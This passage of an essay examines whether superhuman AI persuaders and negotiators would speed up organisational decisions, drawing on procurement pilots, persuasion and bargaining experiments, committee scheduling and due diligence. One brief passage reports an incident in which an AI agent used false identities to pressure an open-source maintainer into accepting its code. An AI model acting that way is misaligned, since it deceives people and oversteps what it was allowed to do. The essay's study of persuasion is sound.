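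The two hours don't include the preparation by Walmart's staff. Buyers had to describe what they wanted precisely enough for 150 firms to bid on the same thing. They also scored suppliers and prequalified the ones that could do the job, so that the lowest bid would come from a firm they were prepared to use. The chatbot pilot needed similar preparation. The chatbot could reply instantly because Walmart's staff had already chosen the suppliers, decided which concessions it could trade for which, and got the colleagues responsible to approve those trade-offs.

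Preparation of this kind can be shared across many contracts. If it takes twelve weeks and serves 100 suppliers, it averages less than a day of calendar time per supplier, and next year's renewals can reuse most of it. Sharing it doesn't speed up the first supplier's contract, which still takes about 95 days from the company's decision to negotiate to the supplier's signature, including 11 days of bargaining.

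AI could also shorten the preparation by drafting the scorecards, searching old contracts for concessions that past buyers had accepted, and proposing a list of trade-offs the same day. Finance and legal staff would still have to approve the list, and they might take longer over it than over a single contract, because the software would repeat any mistake in the approved limits in every deal it made.

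The deals in these examples are small and their terms are standard. In procurement, software usually handles tail spend, the many minor purchases that make up a small part of a company's costs. The average price in Anthropic's marketplace was about $20. Walmart had approved its suppliers before the bargaining began, and Anthropic's traders were colleagues. If such a contract goes wrong, the company can cancel it or buy elsewhere, so it can let software sign without further review.

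The factory's land purchase has none of these advantages. The company will buy one plot, so it can't spread the preparation over a hundred deals. The terms include a road and tax relief that no template covers, and the landowner is not on any list of approved suppliers. She might let an agent sell above a certain price, but the county can't let its agent grant tax relief until the council has voted on the limits. After that wait, the bargaining might take an evening.

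## How people and institutions slow down when they distrust the persuader

Defensive slowing is the extra checking or waiting that people add because they distrust the persuader. For example, a landowner might agree to a sale in an evening if she trusted the buyer's AI agent, but she knows that it works for the buyer and argues better than anyone she has dealt with. If she responds by hiring a lawyer and ordering her own valuation, the agent's skill has added weeks to the sale.

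### Why a very good persuader may convince less

Suppose the county's planning officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the factory's lorries won't clog the main road, and then she hears a good argument that they won't. In her experience, 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones come with a good argument, since it is harder to make a good case for something false. Of 100 claims like this one, 30 are true, and 24 of those come with a good argument. The other 70 are false, and 28 of those come with one. So 24 of the 52 good arguments support true claims, and she should now think there is a 46% chance that the lorries won't clog the road.

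Now suppose the argument comes from an AI that can make an equally good case for a claim whether or not it is true. All 100 claims come with a good argument and 30 of them are true, so her belief stays at 30%. Even if the argument is the best she has ever heard, she would have heard one just as good if the claim were false.

She also loses the evidence she used to get from weak arguments. A weak case from a human consultant would have lowered her belief in the claim to 12.5%, and she could have rejected it that afternoon.

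If she needs to be 75% sure before she approves the plan, three ordinary, independent arguments would be enough, raising her belief from 30% to 46%, 63% and then 77%, but no number of arguments from the AI would be. She needs independent evidence, such as a traffic study, which might take three weeks. If such studies are right 90% of the time, a favourable one would raise her belief from 30% to 79%.

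The belief stays at exactly 30% only if she is certain that the persuader is an AI that always has a good argument. If she thinks it is equally likely to be an ordinary persuader, hearing a good argument raises her belief to about 36%. The example also assumes that she can't check the argument. If the AI points her to a traffic study that the county did last year, she can look it up in ten minutes and no longer needs a new study.

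Delays caused by distrust can use up most of the time an AI negotiator saves. If the AI cut the factory's fourteen weeks of bargaining to two, but the county then spent eight weeks on an outside valuation and a legal review it would otherwise have skipped, the company would save four weeks instead of twelve.

### How people guard against persuasion

In their 1994 persuasion knowledge model, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn over their lives how salespeople and advertisers work, and that a remark changes its meaning once the listener recognises it as a tactic. A car dealer's compliment, for example, then comes across as part of the sales pitch. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) that people could not benefit from relying on what others tell them unless they had ways to avoid being misled. They distinguish vigilance towards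 the source, which concerns whether the speaker knows the subject and means well, from vigilance towards the content, which concerns whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. A superhuman AI would know its subject well and could fit its claims to the listener's beliefs, especially as listeners in the laboratory mostly failed to spot inaccurate claims. The main reason to suspect it would therefore be its motives.

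### Telling people that the persuader is an AI

The largest reaction to disclosure comes from telephone sales. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) used data on more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not disclose they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When customers learned at the start of the call that the caller was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came later or if the customer had used AI before.

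These customers were curt with the chatbot because they thought it knew less and had less empathy than a person. A superhuman negotiator would have the opposite reputation, so the result may not carry over. The calls also became shorter. A landowner can also cut a call short, but a planning officer can't hang up on an applicant.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The effect was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference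 that could easily be chance. It was practically the same with the AI label as with no label. Older readers, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label was news to most readers and did not fail because they had already guessed. The gap may exist because a reader can judge a written argument on its merits, whereas a person buying a loan by phone has to rely on the caller. The studies that find a penalty also often measure how people rate messages, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, lists experiments in which people rated AI-labelled arguments as less persuasive or preferred vaccine messages from a health authority.

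Knowing the persuader's purpose seems to matter more than knowing that it is an AI. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (July 2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive bot about one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label stating that the partner was an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This reduction is close to the halving that a short warning produced in the AI literacy experiments.

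The people who knew the bot's purpose also had longer conversations. They wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the group without any disclosure, and 15.5% of them disagreed outright at some point, compared with 7.1%. The researchers made everyone stay for at least two rounds, so participants were closer to the planning officer's position than to the phone customer's. The difference in length is tiny, but it is direct evidence that suspicion can lengthen a conversation while making it less effective.

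Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Going by these experiments, that rule alone will neither weaken persuasion much nor slow anybody down. But even without a label, the landowner knows that the company's agent wants her to sell, and roughly at what price, so she starts out in much the same position as the third group.

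Knowing a persuader's purpose doesn't always help people resist. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned some shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books as sponsored. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that chance could explain. The book was free, so shoppers had little to lose by ignoring the warning, whereas a landowner could lose a lot.

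### Bargaining with someone labelled AI

Researchers know less about negotiation than about persuasion. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on how closely people's dealings with AI negotiators resemble their dealings with each other. The most direct test is a bargaining game in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026). In each of ten rounds, the same three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI, but all 2,234 participants were people.

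In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled human. They were included in the final deal slightly less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. The gap began with the first offer, when players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. It barely changed over the ten rounds, and it was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person.

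The game has a two-minute limit, so it can't show how much time suspicion adds to a real negotiation. But a lower opening offer leaves the two sides further apart, and in the model of stubborn bargainers, how long they hold out depends largely on the gap between their demands. An owner who sends an AI might have to accept worse terms or wait longer.

The penalty seems to fall mainly on an AI among humans. In groups where every player was labelled an AI, players earned £0.768 a round, not far below the £0.805 in all-human groups. If the company, the landowner and the county all used agents, much of the disadvantage might disappear. The experiment measured only reactions to the label, since the labelled players bargained no better than anyone else. A superhuman agent might recover the lost 18%, or people might offer it even less because they fear its skill.

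### Institutions that add time on purpose

Some institutions already use delay to protect people against persuasion. Banks in Britain normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, according to HM Treasury, they have been allowed to hold certain payments for up to 72 hours longer, for a maximum of four business days in all. The rule targets frauds in which the fraudster convinces victims to send the money themselves.

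*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, explains how banks should use the extra time. A bank needs a factual basis for suspecting fraud, and an unusual payment is not enough by itself. The bank has to use the time to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police, and must not hold the money longer than that requires. It also has to refund any interest or charges that the delay causes. Some firms warned the regulator that a victim who trusts the fraudster will try another bank if her own refuses, and they wanted to use the delay to talk her out of paying. The regulator confirmed that the rules allow this, so the delay gives someone other than the fraudster time to persuade her. The delays also affect legitimate payments, which worried some firms.

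Three extra business days would add just over 1% to a factory decision that takes fifty weeks. If two agents struck a deal in an evening, the same delay could stretch the payment from one day to four. Fixed safeguards like this take up a larger share of the total time as everything else gets faster.

Software that can clone a voice has given companies a similar reason to slow down. A finance clerk who gets a call from her director asking for an urgent transfer can no longer rely on recognising the voice. The usual precaution is to hang up and ring the director back on a number on file. That call takes minutes, but if the director is on a long flight, the payment waits until the next day. If the company requires two directors to confirm, it waits for whichever is harder to reach. A more convincing first call doesn't shorten the delay, because the check doesn't depend on what the caller said.

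Other institutions keep the AI out altogether. In April 2025, the European Commission began to exclude AI agents from its online meetings. Heise's *EU Commission bans AI agents in online meetings* reports that the rule appeared on a slide about meeting etiquette and that the Commission confirmed it to Politico. Jackson (2025), in *'No AI Agents are Allowed.' EU Bans Use of AI Assistants*, notes that such assistants often transcribe meetings and take notes, so the ban affects secretarial work more than negotiation. The delay from such a ban varies, because people have to attend the meetings themselves. If the county applied one to the land sale, the company's AI could still draft every reply for a human negotiator. But if the talks took five meetings a week apart, bargaining that could have been finished in an evening would take four weeks.

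Real incidents already show the need for human gatekeepers. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), one agent used false identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused.

### Will decision-makers come to trust it?

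One view on AI risk forums is that politicians and managers will treat a persuasive AI as they treat technical advisers. Such advisers often have an agenda and may, for instance, exaggerate the threats in their own field. Leaders know this, so they listen to the advice but keep the decision for themselves. If they do the same with AI, it will have real influence, but they will still ask for second opinions and keep most of the checks.

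The reply is that a very capable AI would be right more often, and more useful, than any human adviser has been. After it had been right many times, a politician who regretted overruling it might stop doing so. Rivals who trusted their AI would also act sooner than those who checked everything. The first side answers that this would be deference to a competent adviser and has little to do with persuasion. The distinction hardly matters for decision speed, because a council that deferred would decide faster either way. But the council would come to trust its own AI, not the company's.

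This kind of trust takes time to build. If the planning officer checks 30 of the AI's claims and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in ten wrong. To be as confident that it gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong, she would have to check about 300 and find no errors. At ten minutes each, 30 checks take five hours and 300 take fifty, though she could spread them over many applications. But the record only covers claims like the ones she checked. An AI whose owner wanted one very profitable lie could be accurate about everything else, so she would be right to keep checking the claims on which the most money depends. Routine permits would therefore speed up well before factory approvals.

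The evidence on whether suspicion fades is thin. The phone customers with earlier experience of AI penalised the chatbot less, but in the bargaining game, playing ten rounds together made no difference. The players had no way to show that they were more reliable than others, so the game is a weak test of whether a long good record would reduce suspicion.

The AI may also escape suspicion because nobody notices its part in the decision. A councillor may only read a staff memo that it summarised or a consultant's report that it drafted. Most of the e-book shoppers did not notice the steering. Only 22.3% of those whose chatbot openly pushed certain books reported any bias, compared with 14.6% of those whose chatbot was told to hide its intent. The subtler chatbot was also less persuasive, getting 40.7% of shoppers to choose a sponsored book instead of 61.2%. When the researchers revealed the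 steering, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in each of these groups, so most of those who had kept it stood by their choice.

People don't slow down to guard against an AI they haven't noticed, but a council is more accountable for its decisions than a reader with a free book. If the council learned after the vote that the company's AI had written the traffic summary it relied on, it might have to commission a new study and vote again, which could easily take longer than the checks it had skipped.

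## Records of how long organisations take to decide, and the part set by meetings

If a council has to vote again because of a mistake, the delay depends mostly on when it next meets and what else is on its agenda. Organisations face the same waits even without mistakes or distrust. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers asked managers how their biggest decisions had unfolded. The typical decision took about a year, and most stopped and restarted along the way. The time a superhuman negotiator could save depends on why the decisions stopped.

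### How Bradford researchers timed 150 decisions

A team at the University of Bradford collected 150 strategic decisions in British organisations, such as buying a new generation of aircraft, launching a beer or closing a geriatric ward. *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision* (Hickson, 1986) reports that the decisions took between one month and four years, and usually about twelve months. Interruptions lengthened most of them.

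Hickson, Butler and colleagues (1991) describe the method in *Organizacion y decision*. Thirty organisations took part, about two-thirds of those approached, ranging from breweries and banks to universities and health districts. Each chief executive proposed important decisions, and the researchers chose five from each organisation. For 144 of the 150 decisions, they interviewed senior people who had been at the centre of the decision and had them tell the story in order and answer questions. For the other six, one researcher spent hours or days a week inside three organisations for two to three years, and watched three of the six decisions as they happened.

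The interviews took place between 1974 and 1980, and some of the decisions went back to the mid-1960s, so the durations come largely from memory. The researchers did not interview middle managers or unions, who might have described other delays. Chief executives may also have suggested the decisions they remembered best, which could easily be the ones that took a long time.

The recorded time ran from the first action anyone recalled that moved the organisation towards a decision until somebody with authority approved it. Hickson thought it virtually impossible to define either end. If the operations director first raised the factory over lunch a year before her January proposal, the recorded time increases from fifty weeks to almost two years. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) questioned whether organisational decisions can be isolated as identifiable events at all. *An empirical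 foundation of strategic decision-making processes*, a study of 70 strategic decisions, deals with part of the problem by measuring gestation time separately from the duration of the process.

If an AI persuaded a board to take up an idea a year sooner, records that count from the formal proposal would not show the time saved. A company could also seem to decide faster in those records just by doing more of the arguing before anyone wrote a proposal.

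### Why some of them took years

The Bradford team had complete data on 136 of the decisions and used a statistical method to group those that unfolded in similar ways. The three groups were roughly similar in size, and Cray, Mallory and colleagues (1988) named them in *Sporadic, Fluid and Constricted Processes*.

Sporadic decisions could easily take two years or more. Managers waited for reports, redid estimates, negotiated with banks or customers, and worked on the decision in bursts, in the corridors, until something more urgent came up. In one case, a nationalised firm wanted to buy a one-third stake in a large customer. Two oil companies, a chemical company and another nationalised industry had an interest in the outcome, and the local government opposed the customer's expansion on environmental grounds. Everyone kept revising their proposals to suit the others.

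Fluid decisions went through formal committees and working groups and took months instead of years. A city council decided to start a lottery little more than a month after its leader came back from holiday. A savings bank, using a special committee that met constantly, took about a year to decide to become a full commercial bank.

Constricted decisions stayed under the control of a chief executive who already had most of the information. An insurance company chose a new records system this way in a few months, without a committee or a formal board meeting.

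Matters that were complex and involved many competing interests were more likely to become sporadic. These two features predicted the type of process correctly about two times in three. Hickson and colleagues give a large and controversial investment in a new plant as an example of a matter likely to become sporadic, so fifty weeks would be rather quick for the factory. A superhuman negotiator might reduce the conflict by finding terms that suit the different interests, but the plan would still be complex.

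The decisions that went through the most committees were among the faster ones. Hickson and colleagues found that a single meeting might be frustratingly unproductive, but a series of them kept people working between meetings and preparing for the next one. Part of the explanation must be that the matters sent to committees were less contentious. The study can't show how much faster the nationalised firm would have moved if it had given its purchase to a committee.

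*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976) is an older study of 25 decisions. Most of them took more than a year and a third took more than two, according to *incremental decision process model* (2013), a blog's summary of the research. This is a weak source for the figures, but they fit the Bradford range. The blog describes each big decision as a series of small ones. An interruption can send the organisation back to a point it had already passed, so an objection in month ten may delay the decision by much more than the time needed to answer it.

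### Fast and slow computer firms

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, compared eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when a product could be out of date within a year or so. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top team and combined their accounts into a timeline. They measured decision time from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the team's commitment to act.

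The four fast firms took 2.8 months on average to make a decision, and the four slow firms took 14 months. The ten decisions that the study lists individually average 2.4 and 12 months, but the gap is about fivefold either way. Triumph, a fast firm (the names are pseudonyms), chose a new strategic direction, picked a new product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote its budget in six weeks. Omicron, a slow firm, took a year to decide that it needed a new strategy and six more months to choose one.

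The fast teams used no less information than the slow ones. They followed current figures such as bookings, cash and engineering progress, and averaged 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow firms. Triumph's executives did not travel on Mondays because the whole team met that day. Omicron, by contrast, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

Fast teams also considered several options at once. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and going public. When its preferred partner pulled out, it quickly made a deal with its second choice, and the whole decision took three months. Presidential worked on a single product option for nine months, and when that failed it needed five more months to find another.

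The chief executive of each fast firm relied on one or two experienced advisers. Triumph had nobody suitable on the team, so its chief executive hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. Three of the slow firms had no such adviser, and the fourth relied on two executives in their early thirties.

Eisenhardt's finding about conflict is the most important one for an AI persuader. She found no link between how much a team disagreed and how fast it decided, but fast and slow teams differed in how they ended disagreements. All the fast teams tried to reach consensus, and if they failed, the chief executive decided, often with the vice president responsible. At Forefront, some vice presidents still disagreed with the chief executive's choice after he had made it. The slow team at Presidential wanted everyone to agree, which gave every executive a veto, and the debate went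 on for about a year until several opponents had left the company. The team at Omicron also waited about a year, until the vice president of marketing, the main opponent of the plan, had left.

If an AI had won over those opponents in the first month, it could have saved each firm most of a year, which is probably the strongest case for persuasion in these records. But the fast teams got the same result from a simple rule about who decides when people disagree, without changing anyone's mind. An AI might therefore do best to persuade the team to adopt the rule, because it would then have to win only one argument instead of one for every decision.

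Eisenhardt found no link between centralised power and speed. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on a new product for most of a year before his team rejected it. Then, with the annual planning conference less than a month away, he chose a different one by himself. Eisenhardt suggests that powerful executives delay for the same reasons as everyone else, such as anxiety, missing information and lack of time. An AI adviser that is always available and can lay out four options in an afternoon could help with that, if the executive trusts it as much as Triumph's chief executive trusted his old acquaintance.

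Eisenhardt drew her conclusions from only eight firms in one industry and did not test them on other firms. Frequent meetings might not make much difference in a calmer business such as insurance.

### Which interruptions a persuader could remove

Eisenhardt reports that, in older studies, Mintzberg and colleagues traced interruptions and delays to disagreement, and the Bradford team found that resistance by influential people was a leading cause of delay. But the Bradford researchers also rated obstacles on a nine-point scale, which ran from a proposal having to wait because people had other things to deal with, at the bottom, to resistance from outside the organisation, at the top.

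| Cause of the interruption | Case from the records | What a superhuman negotiator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition inside the organisation | Presidential waited until the opponents had left | Win them over, or find terms they accept |
| Opposition from outside | The local government objected to the expansion | Find terms, though the outside body keeps its own timetable |
| Only one option, or a vague one | Presidential had no second product when the first fell through | Prepare and negotiate several options at once |
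| Unreliable information | Managers in sporadic cases paused while staff redid their estimates | Explain the figures, though someone still has to check them |
| Other business | Proposals waited behind more urgent matters | Argue for a higher place on the agenda |
| Budget cycles | A department can only ask for money once a year | Ask for an exception |
| Absent people | The lottery moved ahead once the council leader was back | Very little |

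Using an excellent AI to argue for a higher place on the agenda works only while few proposers have one. If a board has time for six items and twenty proposers each have such an AI, fourteen of them will still have to wait. The AI may help the board choose the right six, but the average wait will be the same.

None of the studies counted how many days each cause took, so nobody can tell how much of the typical Bradford decision's twelve months came from each cause in the table. Causes also overlap. A board may postpone an item because it is too busy, or because a powerful director dislikes the plan and asked for a delay.

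### Newer measurements

Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?*, interviewed 262 chief executives of American and Canadian manufacturers, all Harvard Business School alumni, for about an hour each. They scored how structured each executive's approach to strategy was, for example whether they looked for data before choosing, compared alternatives and invited criticism. Executives who scored one standard deviation higher made about 14% more strategic changes over five years. They took roughly 30% longer to decide on each change, but not significantly longer to carry it out.

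This seems to contradict Eisenhardt, whose fast teams used more information and considered more alternatives, but the findings may be compatible. Her fast teams looked at several options briefly and at the same time, while a structured process can also mean a long study of each one. The studies also measured differently. Eisenhardt reconstructed timelines from whole teams, while Yang and colleagues relied on a telephone interview with the chief executive.

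*How do chief executive officers make strategy?* (Yang, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, reports that firms with more structured practices grew faster and were more profitable. Executives with more structured practices also tended to take longer to decide. That link is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the time goes into thinking that improves results. An AI that hurried such a company into a decision might not help it.

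The interviews took place before capable language models existed. No published study seems to have timed the same company's decisions before and after it adopted AI. The benefits officials in Colorado were no faster with an AI tool, so quicker drafting doesn't necessarily lead to quicker decisions.

### Five committees that meet once a month

Calendar wait can be worked out without interviews. Suppose five committees must approve a plan in turn, and all meet on the same day each month. If the plan is ready at a random time, it waits half a month on average for the first meeting. After that, a plan that one committee approves in March can't reach the next before April.

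If each committee needs two attempts on average, the plan takes ten meetings. The first comes after half a month and the other nine follow at monthly intervals, so approval takes 9.5 months. A perfect advocate who wins every committee at the first attempt needs five meetings, and the plan takes 4.5 months. In general, with n committees, a attempts at each and a gap of m between meetings, the time is

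T = (n × a − ½) × m

Perfect persuasion shortens the approval by five months, to 4.5 months, making it about 2.1 times as fast. Persuasion alone can't shorten it further. If an AI had the 14-point effect found in the laboratory, and so raised each committee's chance of approving from 50% to 64% at every attempt, approval would take 7.3 months.

Approval takes 9.5 months only if the proposer can answer a committee's objections before its next meeting. If each revision takes five weeks, the plan misses a meeting every time. Each of the five failures then adds two months instead of one, and approval takes 14.5 months. An AI that revised the plan in a day would bring this back to 9.5 months, saving as much time as perfect persuasion did without changing any votes. But if revisions already took three weeks, doing them in a day would save no time, because the committee would meet on the same date.

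### Changing the timetable instead

The committees could also change their meeting schedules. The table uses the same plan and five committees. In the first three rows, each committee meets once a month.

| Arrangement | Two attempts at each committee | One attempt at each committee |
|---|---|---|
| All meet on the same day, and the plan goes to them in turn | 9.5 months | 4.5 months |
| The meetings are six days apart, in the order the plan needs | 6.3 months | 1.3 months |
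| All meet on the same day and consider the plan at the same time | 3.3 months | 0.5 months |
| Each holds an extra meeting or written vote within a week of a request | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |

An ordinary advocate with extra meetings finishes in 2.3 months, about half the time a perfect advocate needs with the usual calendar. Spreading the five meetings across the month saves 3.2 months without requiring an extra evening from anyone. An AI that reads everyone's calendar could propose the new schedule in minutes, though each committee would have to agree to move its date.

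If the committees consider the plan at the same time and one asks for a change, the others may have approved an outdated version. Committees often meet in sequence for that reason, so that the finance committee, for example, knows which version it is paying for. The 3.3 months is the wait for the slowest of the five committees, and it assumes that each has an even chance of approving the plan every month, independently of the others.

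Suppose each of a committee's nine members independently has an 80% chance of being free on a given evening. All nine will be free on only 13% of evenings, but at least five will be free on 98%, so a committee that can decide with five members present can hold an extra meeting on almost any evening. A superhuman persuader might be very useful for arranging one, because it only has to get the chair to call the meeting, which is a much smaller request than a vote in favour. Committees meet at short notice in a crisis, but they would be less willing to do it for every applicant with a persuasive assistant, and a chair who gets forty requests a month will go back to a fixed date.

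A written vote removes the need to find a meeting date, but the rules are often stricter. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a board can normally act without a meeting only if every director consents. If nine directors would each independently sign with probability 0.95, all nine would sign only 63% of the time. At a meeting, the same nine would almost certainly produce a majority. Persuasion matters more in a written vote, because an AI that raised each director's probability to 0.99 would raise the chance of unanimous consent to 91%. It would also have to find out which director was holding back and why, but that may take a phone call rather than another three months.

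### How often real bodies meet

The law often sets a minimum number of meetings, and many organisations hold more. Indian company law requires most boards to meet at least four times a year, with no more than 120 days between meetings. If meetings are 120 days apart, a proposal that arrives at a random time waits two months on average for the next one. English parish councils must hold an annual meeting and at least three others. If all five committees in the example met quarterly, an ordinary advocate would need 28.5 months and a perfect one 13.5.

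Research ethics committees often meet about once a month. American federal rules require them to review most riskier studies at a meeting with a majority of members present, so they can't vote by email instead. For certain minimal-risk studies, one experienced member can decide under a quicker procedure. A researcher who redesigned her study to qualify for that procedure wouldn't have to wait for a meeting, and an AI that knew the rules well could help her do it.

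Even an extra meeting can't always take place the next day. English county and district councils normally have to publish an agenda at least five clear days before a meeting, so that the public knows what they will discuss. Even if an AI persuaded every councillor on Monday, they would still have to wait until the following week to vote.

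## Evidence gathering and due diligence as a source of delay

Before a council or a board votes, somebody usually has to check the facts. In the factory example this takes sixteen of the fifty weeks, more than any other part. Some of the work is reading existing documents, such as title deeds, old leases and flood maps, and lawyers with good software could do that faster. But nobody knows the result of the soil test until an engineer has drilled the holes.

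### How long buyers look before they sign

Due diligence is a party's own checking of facts before it commits. In a company takeover, much of it happens in a virtual data room, a secure website where the seller posts contracts, accounts and other papers. SS&C Intralinks' *The Dynamics of Due Diligence* reports a study of more than 900 takeovers that Bayes Business School carried out for Intralinks, which sells data rooms. Deals between 2013 and 2022 took an average of 203 days from the opening of the data room to the public announcement.

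| Length of diligence | Data room to announcement | Announcement to completion or withdrawal | Total | Premium over the share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 49 days | 141 days | 190 days | 30% |
| Medium | 139 days | 104 days | 243 days | 22% |
| Long | 429 days | 135 days | 564 days | 33% |

Deals in the short group spent 90 fewer days in diligence than deals in the medium group but finished only 53 days sooner, because they took longer to close after the announcement.

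These durations include much more than reading. Liu and Officer (2019), in *Inside the "Black Box" of Private Merger Negotiations*, studied the official filings on 1,324 American takeovers and found that the private phase averaged 199 days when several bidders competed and 135 days when there was only one. Bidders typically had more than 100 days to study the company before they made a first offer. In one of the deals, the head of Analog Devices phoned the chip maker Hittite Microwave on 13 November 2013. The companies signed a confidentiality agreement 39 days later, and the buyer could not see the private papers until then, so better reading software would not have shortened that wait. Analog Devices made its first offer 83 days after signing.

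After a takeover is announced, shareholders and often regulators have to approve it. *Takeover Duration and Negotiation Process*, a preliminary draft by Calcagno, de Bodt and Demidova (2017), cites an average of about 65 trading days, or three months, for more than 25,000 American takeovers.

Due diligence has been taking longer even as the software for it has improved. It averaged 124 days for deals between 2008 and 2012. Dealmakers told the researchers that they now involve more people and have more to check, such as data protection and environmental standards. The pandemic also explains part of the rise. If AI makes reading take less effort, buyers may read more, and they would then know more about the target without signing any sooner.

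Several interviewees blamed sellers for taking too long to assemble documents and answer questions. An AI working for the seller could fill the data room before the first bidder calls and answer routine questions the same day. That might save more time than speeding up the buyer's review.

### Reading with AI

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025) compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on questions that law firms supplied. The lawyers reported taking 38 minutes and 36 seconds per answer on average, while the tools took between 29 seconds and about six minutes. At least one tool scored higher than the lawyers on four of the seven tasks, but the lawyers did better at marking up contracts and searching public company filings. Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

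AI saves much less time when a person still checks its answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases for a court in Los Angeles, with or without an AI that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and cited the passage supporting it. The students with the AI were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate. They saved up to 34% of the time on the requirements that took the most searching.

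Suppose lawyers' reading takes 30 of the 139 days in a medium-length diligence and nothing else can run alongside it. Cutting the reading time by 25.9% would shorten the diligence by about eight days. To save all 30 days, the buyer would have to accept the AI's answers without checking them.

A lawyer can quickly check a clause that the AI points to, but if the AI reports that the contract has no such clause, she may have to read the whole contract to be sure. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on reviewing contract clauses and counted how often they wrongly reported finding nothing relevant. Larger models were not always better. AI also has persistent trouble extracting figures from funds' spreadsheets because their layouts vary so much, according to *FinSheet-Bench* (2026).

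*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built with a German law firm and tested on the documents of two real takeovers, 76 in one and 73 in the other. The best model sorted 98.1% and 95.2% of them correctly into 72 categories. All 41 facts that the researchers checked were correct, though that is a small sample. The tool leaves legal judgements and risk ratings to the lawyers, and the researchers have not yet measured whether it saves the lawyers time.

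*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. The best of 22 configurations, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the experts' criteria at a cost of $6.73 per task. Hahn and colleagues work for an AI vendor, but they report that the agents often found the important fact and failed to act on it. In one takeover, the buyer could have cut its offer by $1.25 million by moving the closing date. Several agents noticed that the buyer had the right to choose the date, but every attempt by the leading models missed the saving. For now, a buyer who relied on such an agent would gather evidence sooner but still need someone to work out what to do about it.

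### Evidence that does not exist yet

Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid vaccine on 27 July 2020. They applied for emergency authorisation in the United States 116 days later, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it 21 days after that. If a perfect advocate had persuaded the agency on the day of the application, authorisation would have come 116 days after the trial began instead of 137.

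Persuasion could not have eliminated most of the 116 days. Participants received two injections three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second. This took about twelve weeks from the day half the volunteers had received their first injection. The companies also had to wait for enough people to fall ill to compare the vaccinated group with the others. The trial had about 44,000 volunteers. Recruiting more makes cases accumulate faster, but it doesn't shorten the two months of follow-up. An advocate could have asked the FDA to accept one month, but the agency would then have known less about side effects that take longer to appear.

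That trial tested a very effective vaccine during a pandemic. Amodei's argument that better treatments need shorter trials applies to the number of cases needed, but much less to the follow-up.

Wildlife surveys can only be done at certain times of year. If the factory were in England and the plot had a pond, the company might have to find out whether great crested newts, a protected species, lived there. Surveyors look for them between mid-March and mid-June, usually on at least four visits, or test the water for newt DNA between 15 April and 30 June. A company that first notices the pond in mid-July has to wait nine months to take a water sample.

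A good AI could have noticed the pond on a map in January, while there was still time to book the surveyors. Such early warning is probably the largest time saving AI can offer on physical evidence, and it requires no persuasion. In many parts of England the company could also avoid the survey by paying into a scheme that creates ponds elsewhere. Under that procedure, the authorities no longer need to know whether this particular pond has newts.

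### Twitter in eleven days

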